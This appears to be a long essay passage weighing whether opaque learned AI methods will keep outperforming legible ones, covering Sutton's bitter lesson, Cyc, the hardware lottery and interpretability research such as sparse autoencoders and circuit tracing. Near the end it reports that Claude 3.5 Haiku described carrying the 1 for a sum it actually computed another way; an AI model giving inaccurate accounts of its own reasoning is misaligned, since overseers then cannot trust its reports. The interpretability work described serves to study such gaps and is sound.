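Scientists can test whether a learned model's behavior matches the physical equations, with mixed results. Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam gave Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei, simple artificial disturbances, such as a patch of heating in the tropics, and it responded much as theory predicts. Tobias Selz and George Craig found that the same model fails to reproduce the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of very small differences in the starting conditions. A model can therefore forecast well without following the physics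 in every respect. Meteorologists can accept this more easily than most users of opaque systems, because they can check each forecast against the actual weather within days.

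## How far past wins support a prediction

The inductive argument is that opaque methods have kept winning in games, speech, language and vision, so they will probably keep winning. Its strength depends first on what each case is an example of, and then on how many separate cases there are, who picked them, and whether the cause of the earlier wins is still present.

### The steps, graded twice

Each row below describes a change in the leading kind of system. The third column bears on Sutton's claim, and the fourth bears on the argument about transparency. The grades are rough, and a reasonable person could change several of them slightly.

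| Field | Change | Did hand-built knowledge fall? | Did legibility fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Planning programs such as PARADISE to Deep Blue, 1997 | No, it rose | Partly |
| Chess | Stockfish's hand-written evaluation to a network, 2020 | Yes | Yes |
| Chess | Stockfish's network gains hand-chosen inputs, versions 18 and 19 | No, it rose | No |
| Go | Pattern libraries to Monte Carlo tree search, 2006 | Yes | Partly |
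| Go | Monte Carlo tree search to AlphaGo, 2015 | Partly | Yes |
| Go | AlphaGo Master to AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Yes | No |
| Speech | Hearsay-II to Harpy, 1976 | Hardly | Partly |
| Speech | Harpy to hidden Markov models, 1980s | Partly | Partly |
| Speech | Gaussian mixtures to deep networks, 2011 | No | Hardly |
| Speech | Pronunciation dictionaries to end-to-end networks, 2019 | Yes | Partly |
| Language | Translation rules to phrase tables, 2000s | Yes | Partly |
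| Language | Phrase tables to neural translation, 2016 | Hardly | Yes |
| Language | Parsers and taggers to BERT, 2018 | Yes | Yes |
| Vision | Fisher vectors to AlexNet, 2012 | Yes | Partly |
| Vision | Convolution to vision transformers, 2020 | Yes | No |

In eight of the fifteen rows, the winning system clearly used less hand-built knowledge than the losing one, but it was clearly less legible in only two of those eight. In the AlphaGo Zero and vision transformer rows, for instance, the losing system was already opaque.

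Phrase-based and neural translation systems both learned from translated text, so the main difference was whether an engineer could look up what the system had learned. The neural systems, which engineers could not inspect this way, won. Of the four histories, this one comes closest to testing legibility itself. But phrase tables could have tens of millions of entries, so the phrase-based systems were only partly legible.

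### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century how much a run of successes should raise one's confidence in the next. After s successes in n trials, the rule gives the next trial a probability of success of

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Sutton offers four fields and four wins, so the figure for a fifth field is 5/6, or about 83%.

Suppose general methods win in each field with some fixed probability p, and that at the start every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Four wins in a row have probability p⁴, which averages 1/5 over all values of p. Five in a row have probability p⁵, which averages 1/6. The probability of a fifth win, given four, is therefore 1/6 divided by 1/5, or 5/6.

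The four fields weren't independent, though this calculation treats them as if they were. Speech recognition and vision adopted graphics processors and deep networks within a couple of years of each other. Jelinek's group applied its speech formula to translation, and Google's researchers extended the transformer from text to images. If all four wins had one cause, they count as one success in one trial, and the rule gives 2/3. The number of independent cases is presumably between one and four. Two, for instance, would give 3/4.

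With so little data, the starting assumption strongly affects the estimate. The rule gives 1/2 before any observations, so counting the whole history of AI as one case raises the estimate only to 2/3. The rule also requires that p stay the same from one field to the next, and that nobody chose the cases for their outcomes.

Applying the figure to a different kind of design is a larger problem. Suppose a model learns everything from data, but under a constraint that keeps it readable. It is legible, like past losers, but it learned its knowledge, like past winners. The rule gives it a 1/6 chance of beating its opaque rival if we group it with the losers, and a 5/6 chance if we group it with the winners. The right grouping depends on which property made the losers lose, and the translation row is the only one in which legibility varied while the source of the knowledge stayed much the same.

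### The choice of cases

Someone illustrating the lesson would naturally pick fields where it held. In the extreme case, an author who lists only wins would produce a list of four wins whatever the true value of p, so the estimate should stay at 1/2. Sutton's list is stronger evidence than that, because chess, speech and vision were central problems of AI long before anyone knew how they would turn out. But he wrote the list after the results were known, and he didn't say how he chose the fields.

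Nielsen points out that nobody builds operating systems or pocket calculators with deep learning, and that better algorithms based on human understanding have contributed far more to factoring large whole numbers than faster chips have. He expects the reply that these aren't AI problems, and thinks that reply amounts to defining AI as whatever hand-written programs do badly. His criticism seems half right. A forecaster could fairly leave out calculators, because their designers know the exact procedure for getting every answer and nobody has one for recognising a dog. But the forecaster would have to draw that line before seeing which methods won.

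The General Problem Solver is a more awkward case from AI's own early history. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote it in the late 1950s to solve any problem that a person could state formally. It compared the current situation with the goal, picked an action that would reduce the difference, and set a subgoal if that action wasn't yet possible. It solved logic exercises and puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, but it couldn't handle much larger problems because the number of possibilities grew too quickly.

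Researchers who then supplied specialist knowledge did better. DENDRAL, begun at Stanford University in 1965, used chemists' knowledge of how molecules break apart to work out their structure from laboratory measurements. MYCIN, also from Stanford, used several hundred rules to recommend treatment for bacterial infections. Victor Yu and colleagues tested it in 1979 on ten cases of meningitis. Outside specialists, who didn't know which recommendations came from a program, rated 65% of MYCIN's acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty.

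MYCIN was also legible, since a doctor could ask why it needed a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion and see the rules involved. So for about two decades, adding hand-written knowledge looked like the lesson of AI research. Counting this period as a defeat for general methods changes Laplace's figure to 5/7, about 71%.

Sutton could answer that two decades is the short term, and that hand-written rules eventually lost their lead. MYCIN never went into routine use, and large rule bases proved expensive to maintain. But hand-written rules lost to learning methods, which worked quite differently from the General Problem Solver. If one general method's success counts as a success for all of them, general methods get as many attempts as they need, while each hand-built design has to hold up against every one. The case is also weak evidence about opacity, since people could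 follow the General Problem Solver's goals and subgoals about as easily as MYCIN's rules.

### Cyc

Cyc has been the longest test of hand-written knowledge. Douglas Lenat's earlier programs had produced a burst of promising discoveries and then stalled, which persuaded him that a machine needed a large store of common sense before it could learn much for itself. In 1984 he began writing one in logic, with statements such as "people stay dead after they die". He predicted that once the store was large enough, Cyc would begin to learn by reading and running its own experiments.

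Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, estimates that Cyc took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work to produce about 30 million assertions. That is nearly $7 an assertion, and about 60 assertions per person per working day. Lenat repeatedly announced that a breakthrough was close, but it never came, and Liu judges the project a failure.

Cyc had some practical use. According to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, the CIA asked for its help with forestalling terrorism, Goldman Sachs with detecting insider trading, and the Cleveland Clinic with streamlining databases. Stephen Wolfram, who has spent decades on his own system for representing knowledge in symbols, is kinder to Cyc than Liu is. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), he calls it "a magnificent experiment" that demonstrated the need for something beyond logic.

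Cyc is strong evidence for Sutton in one respect. It had forty years of work, so defenders of hand-built knowledge can't say, as they often can, that the project had too little time. They can still say it had too little money, since $200 million over forty years is $5 million a year. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) cites an estimate of more than $12 million for training GPT-3 alone.

Cyc's lesson about legibility is less clear. Anyone could read a single assertion, or the chain of assertions behind an answer, but nobody could hold 30 million of them in mind or foresee how they would combine. People also had to type everything in, which is an obvious explanation for Cyc's failure to start learning and has nothing to do with readability. Near the end of his life, Lenat proposed joining an engine like Cyc to large language models to make the models more trustworthy and predictable. The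 readable part would then check the opaque one instead of competing with it.

### What "eventually" rules out

Sutton writes that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective, and that breakthroughs "eventually" come from scaling computation. Nielsen complains that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. He guesses, admittedly without evidence, that Deep Blue would have easily beaten a 1997 program built like AlphaZero. If he is right, someone choosing a design in 1997 would have been right to ignore the lesson, even though it was true.

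Without a deadline, no result can count against the claim that scalable methods eventually win. Whenever a hand-built design is ahead, a defender can say that its rival hasn't had enough compute yet. On this reading, Stockfish's titles since 2020 don't refute the lesson, and further titles wouldn't either.

The scaling hypothesis is a related idea that a model's abilities grow with compute. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) draw a similar distinction between a weak version and a strong one. In the weak version, error falls as a power of compute, which measurements could disprove. In the strong version, new abilities appear unexpectedly as error falls. They argue that the strong version can't be falsified because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when.

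A developer can often forecast how well a larger model will predict text, but customers pay for performance on tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined existing data and found that task performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the scaling pattern. If extrapolating from small models to large ones of the same kind works less than half the time, extrapolating from past wins in chess to some future design deserves a good deal of caution.

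One way to test the bitter lesson is to choose a dozen fields and specify in advance, for each, a task, a measure of success, a limit on running costs and the piece of human knowledge in dispute. The prediction would be that within ten years, a design without that knowledge will beat the best design that has it. If this fails in more than a third of the fields, the lesson is a poor forecasting rule, however well it describes the past.

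Chess is close to such a deadline. If the disputed knowledge is Stockfish's hand-written search rules, and the ten years start with AlphaZero's announcement, a program without those rules has until the end of 2027 to take Stockfish's title. Sutton's claim that progress from built-in knowledge "plateaus" can be checked without waiting for a deadline. Stockfish did not plateau in the years before 2020, and the networks that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained on molecules improved faster with compute when they had more built-in structure.

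The argument about transparency needs a separate test that varies only whether the model must be readable. A dozen more cases in which scalable methods outperformed hand-built knowledge wouldn't settle the argument.

### Data and money as rival causes

Sutton attributes the past wins of scalable methods to the falling price of compute. If another factor was a major cause, the wins may not continue once that factor changes.

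Data grew along with compute in almost every case, from AlexNet to the vision transformers. AlphaGo Zero is the clearest exception because it made its own data by playing against itself, but that is possible only in a field with exact rules. If data was the limiting factor, general methods should do worst in fields where examples are rare and expensive to collect.

Investment is harder to separate from the cause Sutton gives. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has found that the compute used to train notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. It attributes most of that growth to increased spending and less to better hardware. Since 2018, according to its *Data on AI Models*, the biggest driver of growth for frontier models has probably been the number of chips in each training cluster.

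If the price of compute halves every two years, a constant budget buys 32 times as much after ten years. Compute that grows 4.4-fold a year increases about 2.7 million-fold over the same period. Measured in doublings, cheaper computation of the kind Sutton's essay describes would account for roughly a quarter of that growth, and most of the rest comes from people deciding to spend more.

Funding goes to methods that seem to be working, which makes success partly self-reinforcing. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes this process in research generally. Once a family of models becomes fashionable, its results improve because it attracts follow-up work, more tuning and better configurations. Researchers then take the improvement as proof that the family was better all along. Some of the opaque methods' lead over legible ones may have arisen this way. This can't explain how the lead began,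 though, because AlexNet's approach was unfashionable when it won in 2012.

### The hardware argument

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, proposed instead that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. She calls this the hardware lottery.

Her main example is the delay in recognising deep neural networks. By her account, researchers had invented backpropagation, the standard way of training such networks, by 1963 and reinvented it twice by 1988. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues paired it with convolutional networks. But deep networks didn't gain wide acceptance until about three decades after most of their components had been invented. Training them consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers. An ordinary processor handles long sequences of varied instructions well, but it has to fetch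 its data through a single narrow channel, so during training it spends much of its time waiting for it.

Graphics processors, which engineers developed for games and animation, can do thousands of simple multiplications at once. Hooker calls their arrival in AI research a fluke. She points out that a 2012 Google project used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats, and that a project a year later did the same job with two cores and four graphics processors.

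On Hooker's account, symbolic AI, the legible tradition of MYCIN and Cyc, once benefited from the same kind of luck with its tools that later helped opaque methods. LISP and Prolog, the field's main programming languages until the mid-1990s, suited logical rules and were awkward for neural networks. Several of the specialised machines that companies and governments paid for in the 1980s also favoured logic. She thinks the long popularity of symbolic methods can't be separated from how well they fitted these tools.

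The forecast depends on why general methods win. If they win because they are general, there is no particular reason to expect better chips to help readable designs. But they may win because today's chips are built for multiplying grids of numbers. In that case, a readable model that works through many small branching decisions has a handicap unrelated to its readability, and different chips could remove it. Hooker's example of a design penalised by current hardware is the capsule network, which was meant to help image recognition systems capture how parts fit into wholes. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors, but its performance collapsed on graphics processors and similar chips. Capsule networks aren't particularly legible, so the example shows only that this kind of handicap exists.

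She also expects the problem to get worse. By her figures, a new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, so manufacturers build for methods that already sell. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that chips tuned for transformers could lead language model developers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which repeatedly refines a whole passage. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), an essay on how language researchers should respond to large models, is more hopeful. It argues that researchers can write algorithms for chips that aren't yet common and so help create a market for them.

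Hooker concedes that the counterfactual is hard to model, since nobody can rerun the 1980s with graphics processors. Two facts count against a strong form of her argument. Symbolic AI lost its lead despite having favourable programming languages and, for a while, favourable machines. And the network that replaced Stockfish's readable evaluation runs on an ordinary processor, the kind of hardware that had held neural networks back. Its designers had to shape it to fit that processor, so the hardware influenced which network replaced the hand-written evaluation but didn't prevent the replacement.

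### Brooks on cost

In his essay, Sutton counts the human knowledge that goes into a program. Brooks wanted to count everything, including the electricity and the people who design the network, prepare the training data and tune the chips. He argued that, by this measure, every success so far has needed a great deal of human ingenuity.

He also doubted that available compute would keep growing. He wrote that some computer architects were reporting that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was going from one year to twenty. Chips were also no longer becoming more power-efficient as they became faster. The computers in a self-driving car drew about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Training was already too expensive for individuals and most university departments, and he didn't think that was sustainable.

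He has been wrong about the supply of compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. In the first section's toy calculation, a hand-built design had a lead worth four doublings of compute, which lasted eight years when the price of compute halved every two years. With a doubling time of twenty years, the lead would last eighty. At fivefold a year, compute doubles about every five months, so the lead would last less than two years.

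He was closer to right about cost, because spending produced most of the growth. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. It adds that in most areas of life, an approach that needed such increases to make visible progress would be considered to be going badly. That fairly describes the cost, but the people paying evidently found the improvement worth it. High costs help a legible competitor only if it can deliver the same performance for less money.

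Training compute also cannot keep growing at this rate indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year while the supply grows 2.5-fold, their share of the supply doubles every year. If the largest run used 1% of the world's AI chips today, its successor would need all of them in under seven years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* forecasts a slowdown because larger projects take longer to build and investors want to see returns before paying for the next one. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that GPT-5 already used less compute than its predecessor in pretraining, the long first phase of learning from text. This was partly because researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

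Hooker has since argued, in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), that size matters less than developers assume. Hooker's examples are small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters against BLOOM with 176 billion and Falcon with 180 billion. But training compute depends on data as well as size, and is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and BLOOM on about 366 billion, so the smaller model used nearly twice as much compute. Falcon supports Hooker's argument better, since by the same estimate it used about five times as much compute as Llama 3 and still performed worse. Better methods and data clearly also matter, which the hard reading of the bitter lesson leaves out. But better methods aren't necessarily more legible, and Llama 3 is no easier to interpret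 than Falcon.

### "We can't predict what works"

Csaba Szepesvári, a leading reinforcement learning theorist and a colleague of Sutton's at the University of Alberta, rejects this kind of inference. Li (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, summarises a 2020 talk in which Szepesvári called it a fallacy that more data and less structure wins. He said people draw this conclusion from the history of AI, which is still too short to support it. He said the real bitter lesson is that nobody can predict what will work and nobody will try everything, so researchers should divide their efforts among more data, less structure and smarter algorithms. He added that structure is always present, even in gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains nearly every modern network.

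Events in the six years since count against the strongest form of this claim, because some people did predict what would work. Nielsen quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who described OpenAI as betting on a truth others had missed, that simple methods would become powerful with enough scale. Compute then grew by four orders of magnitude, and the bet succeeded. The bet was public and specific, and larger laboratories with more money had declined to make it. That makes its success harder to attribute to luck, although someone is bound to look prescient when enough people place bets.

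Szepesvári's advice is sounder than his claim about prediction. Even the generous figure of 5/6 leaves one chance in six that the next field will break the pattern, and a research community that had abandoned all other approaches would be slow to find out. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling, whose views Li also reports, gives a reason to expect such exceptions. She wants robots that can learn on the job, where data and computation are limited. There, some fairly general built-in structure lets a machine learn from far fewer examples.

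A requirement that people be able to read a model is also structure in Szepesvári's sense. Designers usually add structure because they think the world works that way, but they add this requirement so they can check the model. Whether it hurts performance more as models grow therefore depends on whether the task has accurate solutions that people can read, which we can't learn from the record of past wins.

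## Whether opacity comes from the method or from the world

Some writers think that most tasks people care about have no accurate solution that a person could read. In their view, a good model of human language is hard to follow because the world people talk about is complicated, and any other model that predicted language equally well would be just as hard to follow. Others blame the way developers make today's networks and think a different method could have produced something clearer. Which view is right affects how much developers could gain by looking for a legible design. If no such design exists, their only hope is to understand opaque networks after training.

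### Where a machine would keep its facts

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tweeted his doubt that humans could secure billions of inscrutable numbers against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. The tweet puzzled the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), who replied in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?* He asked whether the programmers of a powerful AI would write facts such as "tires are usually black" into its source code.

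If programmers wrote into an AI's code that tyres are black, they would also have to write that some tyres aren't, that muddy ones don't look black, and so on for everything else in the world. The code would become too long for anyone to follow, and Byrnes points to Cyc as a warning. If they left such facts out, the code would have to define a learning algorithm that finds out about tyres itself. That algorithm might be short and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, a model Yudkowsky counts as inscrutable. Byrnes doesn't think a different format would help, because 175 billion arrows in an unlabelled diagram of causes would be no easier to read than 175 billion numbers in a grid. He also doubts that a much smaller model could hold enough knowledge. An average adult knows 20,000 words, so a model with 175,000 numbers would have fewer than nine per word.

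A simple language model illustrates the difference between a learning program and what it learns. The program reads some text, counts in a table how often each word follows each pair of words, and continues new text with the word that most often came next. A programmer can write it in about ten lines. Suppose its training text contains "the tyre is black" twice and "the tyre is flat" once. The table's entry for "tyre is" then has a count of 2 for "black" and 1 for "flat", so the program gives "black" a probability of 2/3. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the table has room for 125 trillion counts.

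A program can predict the next word by looking up the previous two in a table of which words followed them in the training text. The table may be too long for anyone to read in full, but each entry has a clear meaning, so size alone doesn't make every part of a model unreadable. However, if "wheel was" never appeared in the training text, the program can't predict what comes next, even if the text contains many sentences about tyres. A neural network avoids this problem by representing each word as a list of numbers and reusing the same numbers in every calculation, so training on "tyre is" also changes its predictions after "wheel was". This sharing accounts for much of the network's accuracy, but it also means that no single number stands for tyres.

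Sharing also saves a lot of space. The smaller Llama 3 model learned from nearly 1,900 tokens for each number it stores. Byrnes argues convincingly that a capable system must contain much learned material, but the counting program suggests that this material becomes unreadable partly because of how the system stores it.

### The case that the world is to blame

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) goes further and argues that opacity has little or nothing to do with deep learning. The matrices in the title are the large grids of numbers that make up a neural network.

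The essay first argues that general intelligence probably requires connecting a huge number of simple, uniform units. Human ancestors became more intelligent as their brains grew, even though larger heads made childbirth dangerous. Birds, whose heads must stay light, packed smaller neurons into less space. Engineers spent years writing specialised programs for vision and speech, but simple networks eventually outperformed them. 1a3orn says this isn't proof, and the evidence from animals is weaker than it looks because evolution had to build brains out of cells, so it would probably have missed a rule-based design even if one could work.

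If intelligence requires such units, then matrices are the easiest known version to study. Neurons in a brain fire at different times, which makes their interactions hard to untangle. Even measuring the strength of one connection in a physical device could be a large project. In a digital network, researchers can copy every number, change one and run the network again on the same input. This is a good reason to prefer matrices to artificial brain tissue, but it doesn't help us compare matrices with rules or programs.

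The main argument that opacity comes from the world is that a model trained on all human writing has to deal with everything people write about, possible or impossible. 1a3orn therefore predicts that any model that matches transformers at predicting text will be very hard to interpret at first. The prediction has held up, since no legible model has come close to matching them, but few people with large budgets have tried to refute it.

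1a3orn also thinks researchers will eventually understand these networks, and compares them to the tables of planetary positions that the astronomer Tycho Brahe collected around 1600. The tables looked hopeless, but Johannes Kepler used them to discover the laws of planetary motion. The comparison fits poorly with the main argument, which is that models are hard to read because no short summary of the world exists. Kepler succeeded because a few short laws lay behind the tables. The optimism is justified only if networks also contain a lot of repeated structure.

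Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, doubts that the alternatives to deep learning were ever as legible as they looked. His example is a diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make a pavement wet and slippery. Anyone can read the diagram, but the calculation never uses the variables' names, and the same code could describe how room temperature and exercise affect a person's sleep. If someone replaces the names with random strings, the reader has to work out what each variable represents, which is the same problem researchers face with a neural network.

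This objection is strong against trusting a label that a programmer has attached to a hidden variable, but weaker when the label describes a measurement. In the pneumonia project, "asthma" in a readable rule meant a diagnosis in the patient's record, so a doctor could rely on the word. A reviewer of Wentworth's post also thought its title went too far. If a probabilistic model needs five unlabelled numbers for a task and a network needs 5,000, the probabilistic model is plainly easier to interpret, but people could follow neither if the counts were a trillion and a quadrillion.

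### Do short learning programs stay readable?

In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), Cole Wyeth, who studies the mathematical theory of ideal agents, considers the hope that someone will write a beautiful, well-understood program for intelligence. He thinks a fairly short program of this kind is possible, but he expects it to learn and modify itself until it looks like noise. He describes the essay as intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical support.

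Part of that support is a theorem that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, published in 2006. For any program P that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, a second program can run P and always output the opposite of P's prediction. P gets every digit of this new sequence wrong, yet the second program is only a few lines longer than P. So if P can learn to predict every sequence that programs of up to n characters can generate, P must be at least about n characters long.

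Wyeth applies the theorem to a language model after training, because a trained model can pick up new patterns from its prompt. But the theorem requires success on every sequence up to the limit, including those designed to defeat the predictor, and ordinary text isn't designed that way. The theorem is also about length rather than opacity, and every entry in the counting program's very long table had a meaning.

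His second argument deals with readability more directly. When a file has been compressed as far as possible, it has no patterns left and so looks random. If learning is a kind of compression, a very good learner should end up containing something that looks random too. This seems right, but it partly supports the opposing view that opacity comes from the method. A novel and its compressed copy contain the same story, but only the copy is unreadable. If a developer could store a model's knowledge less compactly and keep it readable, the opacity would come from the choice of storage rather than from the world.

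Wyeth also cites Blum's speedup theorem, by which some problems have no fastest program because a much faster one always exists. In one commenter's sketch of how this can happen, the faster programs replace long calculations with stored answers, so they get longer as they get faster. But the problems in the proof are artificial, and nobody has shown that predicting text has the same property.

### The case for a clearer kind of AI

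In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use Deep Blue as their standard for understanding an AI. They say its engineers could have explained the whole meaning of every number in the program and predicted with some confidence what would happen if they changed one, and that nobody would have added a part without knowing what it did.

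Chess provides some evidence that opacity comes from the method. People could read Stockfish's handwritten evaluation function but not its neural network. Both judged the same positions, so the game can't account for the whole difference in legibility. But the network was also stronger, and someone who thinks opacity comes from the world could reply that the extra strength came from knowledge too complicated to write down legibly.

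A much simpler task avoids this problem. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. A programmer can write that in one line. The network learned to do it almost perfectly, but nobody could tell how from its matrices. After a good deal of work, the researchers found that it converted each number into an angle. It then used formulas such as

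cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

to combine the two angles, and chose the answer whose angle matched the result. This works for the same reason that a clock hand returns to 12 after a full turn. The task was simple and a readable solution of equal accuracy existed, so the opacity came entirely from the training method. 1a3orn counts this kind of work as a success for interpretability, and it is, but it also refutes the claim that the method contributes almost nothing.

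Engineers have a general reason to think the method matters. They usually make a complicated product secure by restricting how people build it, and don't expect to secure an arbitrary product afterwards. A programmer who allows only loops with a fixed number of steps can be sure a program will stop. Without such limits, even a tiny program can be too hard to analyze. One such program takes a positive whole number, halves it if it's even, triples it and adds one if it's odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Mathematicians suspect that the program always stops, and computers have checked every starting number up to 2⁷¹, but nobody has a proof. The essay *search versus design* argues that the method also affects understanding, because designers create a product together with a simple and accurate story of how it works, whereas people who merely search for something that performs well may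 find no such story.

The most plausible legible AI would therefore separate its knowledge of the world from the part that sets its goals and makes its decisions, rather than being a larger Cyc. The knowledge might be too large for anyone to follow, but the decision-making part would be small enough for people to read and perhaps prove things about. Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute spent years on mathematical theories of decision-making that would have suited such a design. Language models don't have this separation, because training puts factual knowledge and decision-making into the same network. Even a system with the separation could behave strangely if it acted on a false belief that nobody could find.

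Nobody has built such a system at a competitive level, so the case for it is mostly theoretical. A legible model that predicted ordinary text as well as a transformer, at a fixed multiple of its compute, would settle the question in Yudkowsky's favour. It would be weaker evidence for his view if researchers rewrote a large part of a trained language model as a readable program without losing accuracy, as Nanda and colleagues did for addition. If many such attempts failed at every level of funding, that would suggest, but could never prove, that the opacity comes from the world.

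On present evidence, both explanations are partly right. A capable model has to be large because the world is varied, and the training method makes it harder to read than a model of its size needs to be. Nobody knows how much of a language model's opacity comes from each.

The source of opacity affects how to interpret the history. If opacity comes mostly from the world, the old designs were legible only because they were still too simple to be accurate. Adding enough knowledge to make them competitive would have made them opaque too, as had already happened to chess programs with too many interacting rules. The history would then not show that legibility made designs lose, but a developer who wanted a transparent, competitive system would have none to choose, even if willing to pay for one. If opacity comes mostly from the method, such a system is possible, and its absence may reflect how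 few people have tried to build one.

### Reading a network after training

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that opacity already causes practical problems. Developers can find a jailbreak only by trying it, and customers avoid AI for some safety-critical and financial work because nobody can fully determine the limits of its behaviour. He thinks researchers who could look inside models might be able to block jailbreaks systematically.

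In 2024 Transluce, an independent research laboratory, investigated why a small Llama model, like many models at the time, answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. The researchers had recorded what kinds of text most strongly activated each neuron in the model, and had trained another model to summarise the results in English. When they asked the question, some of the most active neurons had summaries about the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses, and verse 9.11 does come after verse 9.9. When they suppressed those neurons, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, but pointed out that the same fault in a five-line program would have been trivial to fix.

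### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Stockfish's old evaluation function provides a list of human chess concepts, so researchers can check whether a self-taught network has learned them. Thomas McGrath and colleagues did this in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), working with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. They used Stockfish to calculate terms such as material, mobility and king safety for positions from human games. They then trained simple probes to predict each term from AlphaZero's internal numbers at each layer and at many stages of its training.

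The probes could predict many of the human concepts, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Kramnik also compared games from different stages of training. He judged that the program first learned roughly what the pieces were worth, then became better at king safety, and later at recognising which attacks would succeed. As with BERT, the probe results don't prove that the network uses the concepts. Probing also can't find concepts that aren't on the list.

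In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for useful new concepts in AlphaZero. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered, and searched for a direction in its internal numbers that separated the two. They counted a direction as a useful new concept only if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, and if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero got better at choosing the right moves after training on examples of it.

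Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in the same positions, and attempted a new set. All four did better on the new set. This is encouraging because it suggests that experts can learn something from a network that nobody programmed into it. But the study had only four players and no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's moves. The players also learned from examples, so they may have become better at finding the moves without being able to explain the concept.

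### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers have no list of concepts for language comparable to Stockfish's. At each step of its calculation, a language model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers called activations. Most activations respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has activations, so it represents each concept as a combination of activations.

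A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the combinations. Researchers record the model's activations on a large amount of text. They train the autoencoder to turn each list of activations into a much longer list of "features", most of them zero, and then to rebuild the original list from those features. In a common version, training minimises

(rebuilding error)² + λ × (sum of the features)

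where a larger λ makes the autoencoder use fewer or weaker features.

Suppose there are only two activations, with values 3 and 4. The autoencoder has a "date" feature that contributes (1, 0) per unit, a "price" feature that contributes (0, 1), and a "Bible verse" feature that contributes (0.6, 0.8). Three units of "date" and four of "price" rebuild the activations exactly, with a sum of 7. Five units of "Bible verse" also rebuild them exactly, with a sum of 5, so training favours that answer. This is a reasonable guess if few concepts are present at once, but the model might instead have combined a date with a price.

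Researchers then name a feature by studying the passages that activate it most strongly, and test the name by changing the feature's strength. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three autoencoders, with up to 34 million features, on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers raised the feature to ten times its highest normal value, the model began to output claims that it was the bridge.

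Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, with the rest unexplained. The features also didn't cover everything the model had learned. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

### Circuit tracing

A list of active features doesn't explain how the model gets from a question to an answer. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (both 2025) try to explain this. The researchers first trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder to imitate the parts of the model that process each token separately. They then replaced those parts with the imitation and kept the model's attention fixed at what it had been for a chosen prompt. Wherever the imitation was wrong, they added a correction so that the substitute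 produced exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.

The effect of one feature on the next was now simple enough to calculate directly. The researchers drew a diagram of these effects, removed the weak ones and grouped similar features. Finally, they returned to the original model, changed some features and checked that the output changed as the diagram predicted.

The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed a path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also asked it for 36 + 59. The model used one group of features to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to find its last digit, 5, and combined them to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school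 method of carrying the 1, so the diagram was a better guide to the calculation here than the model's own explanation.

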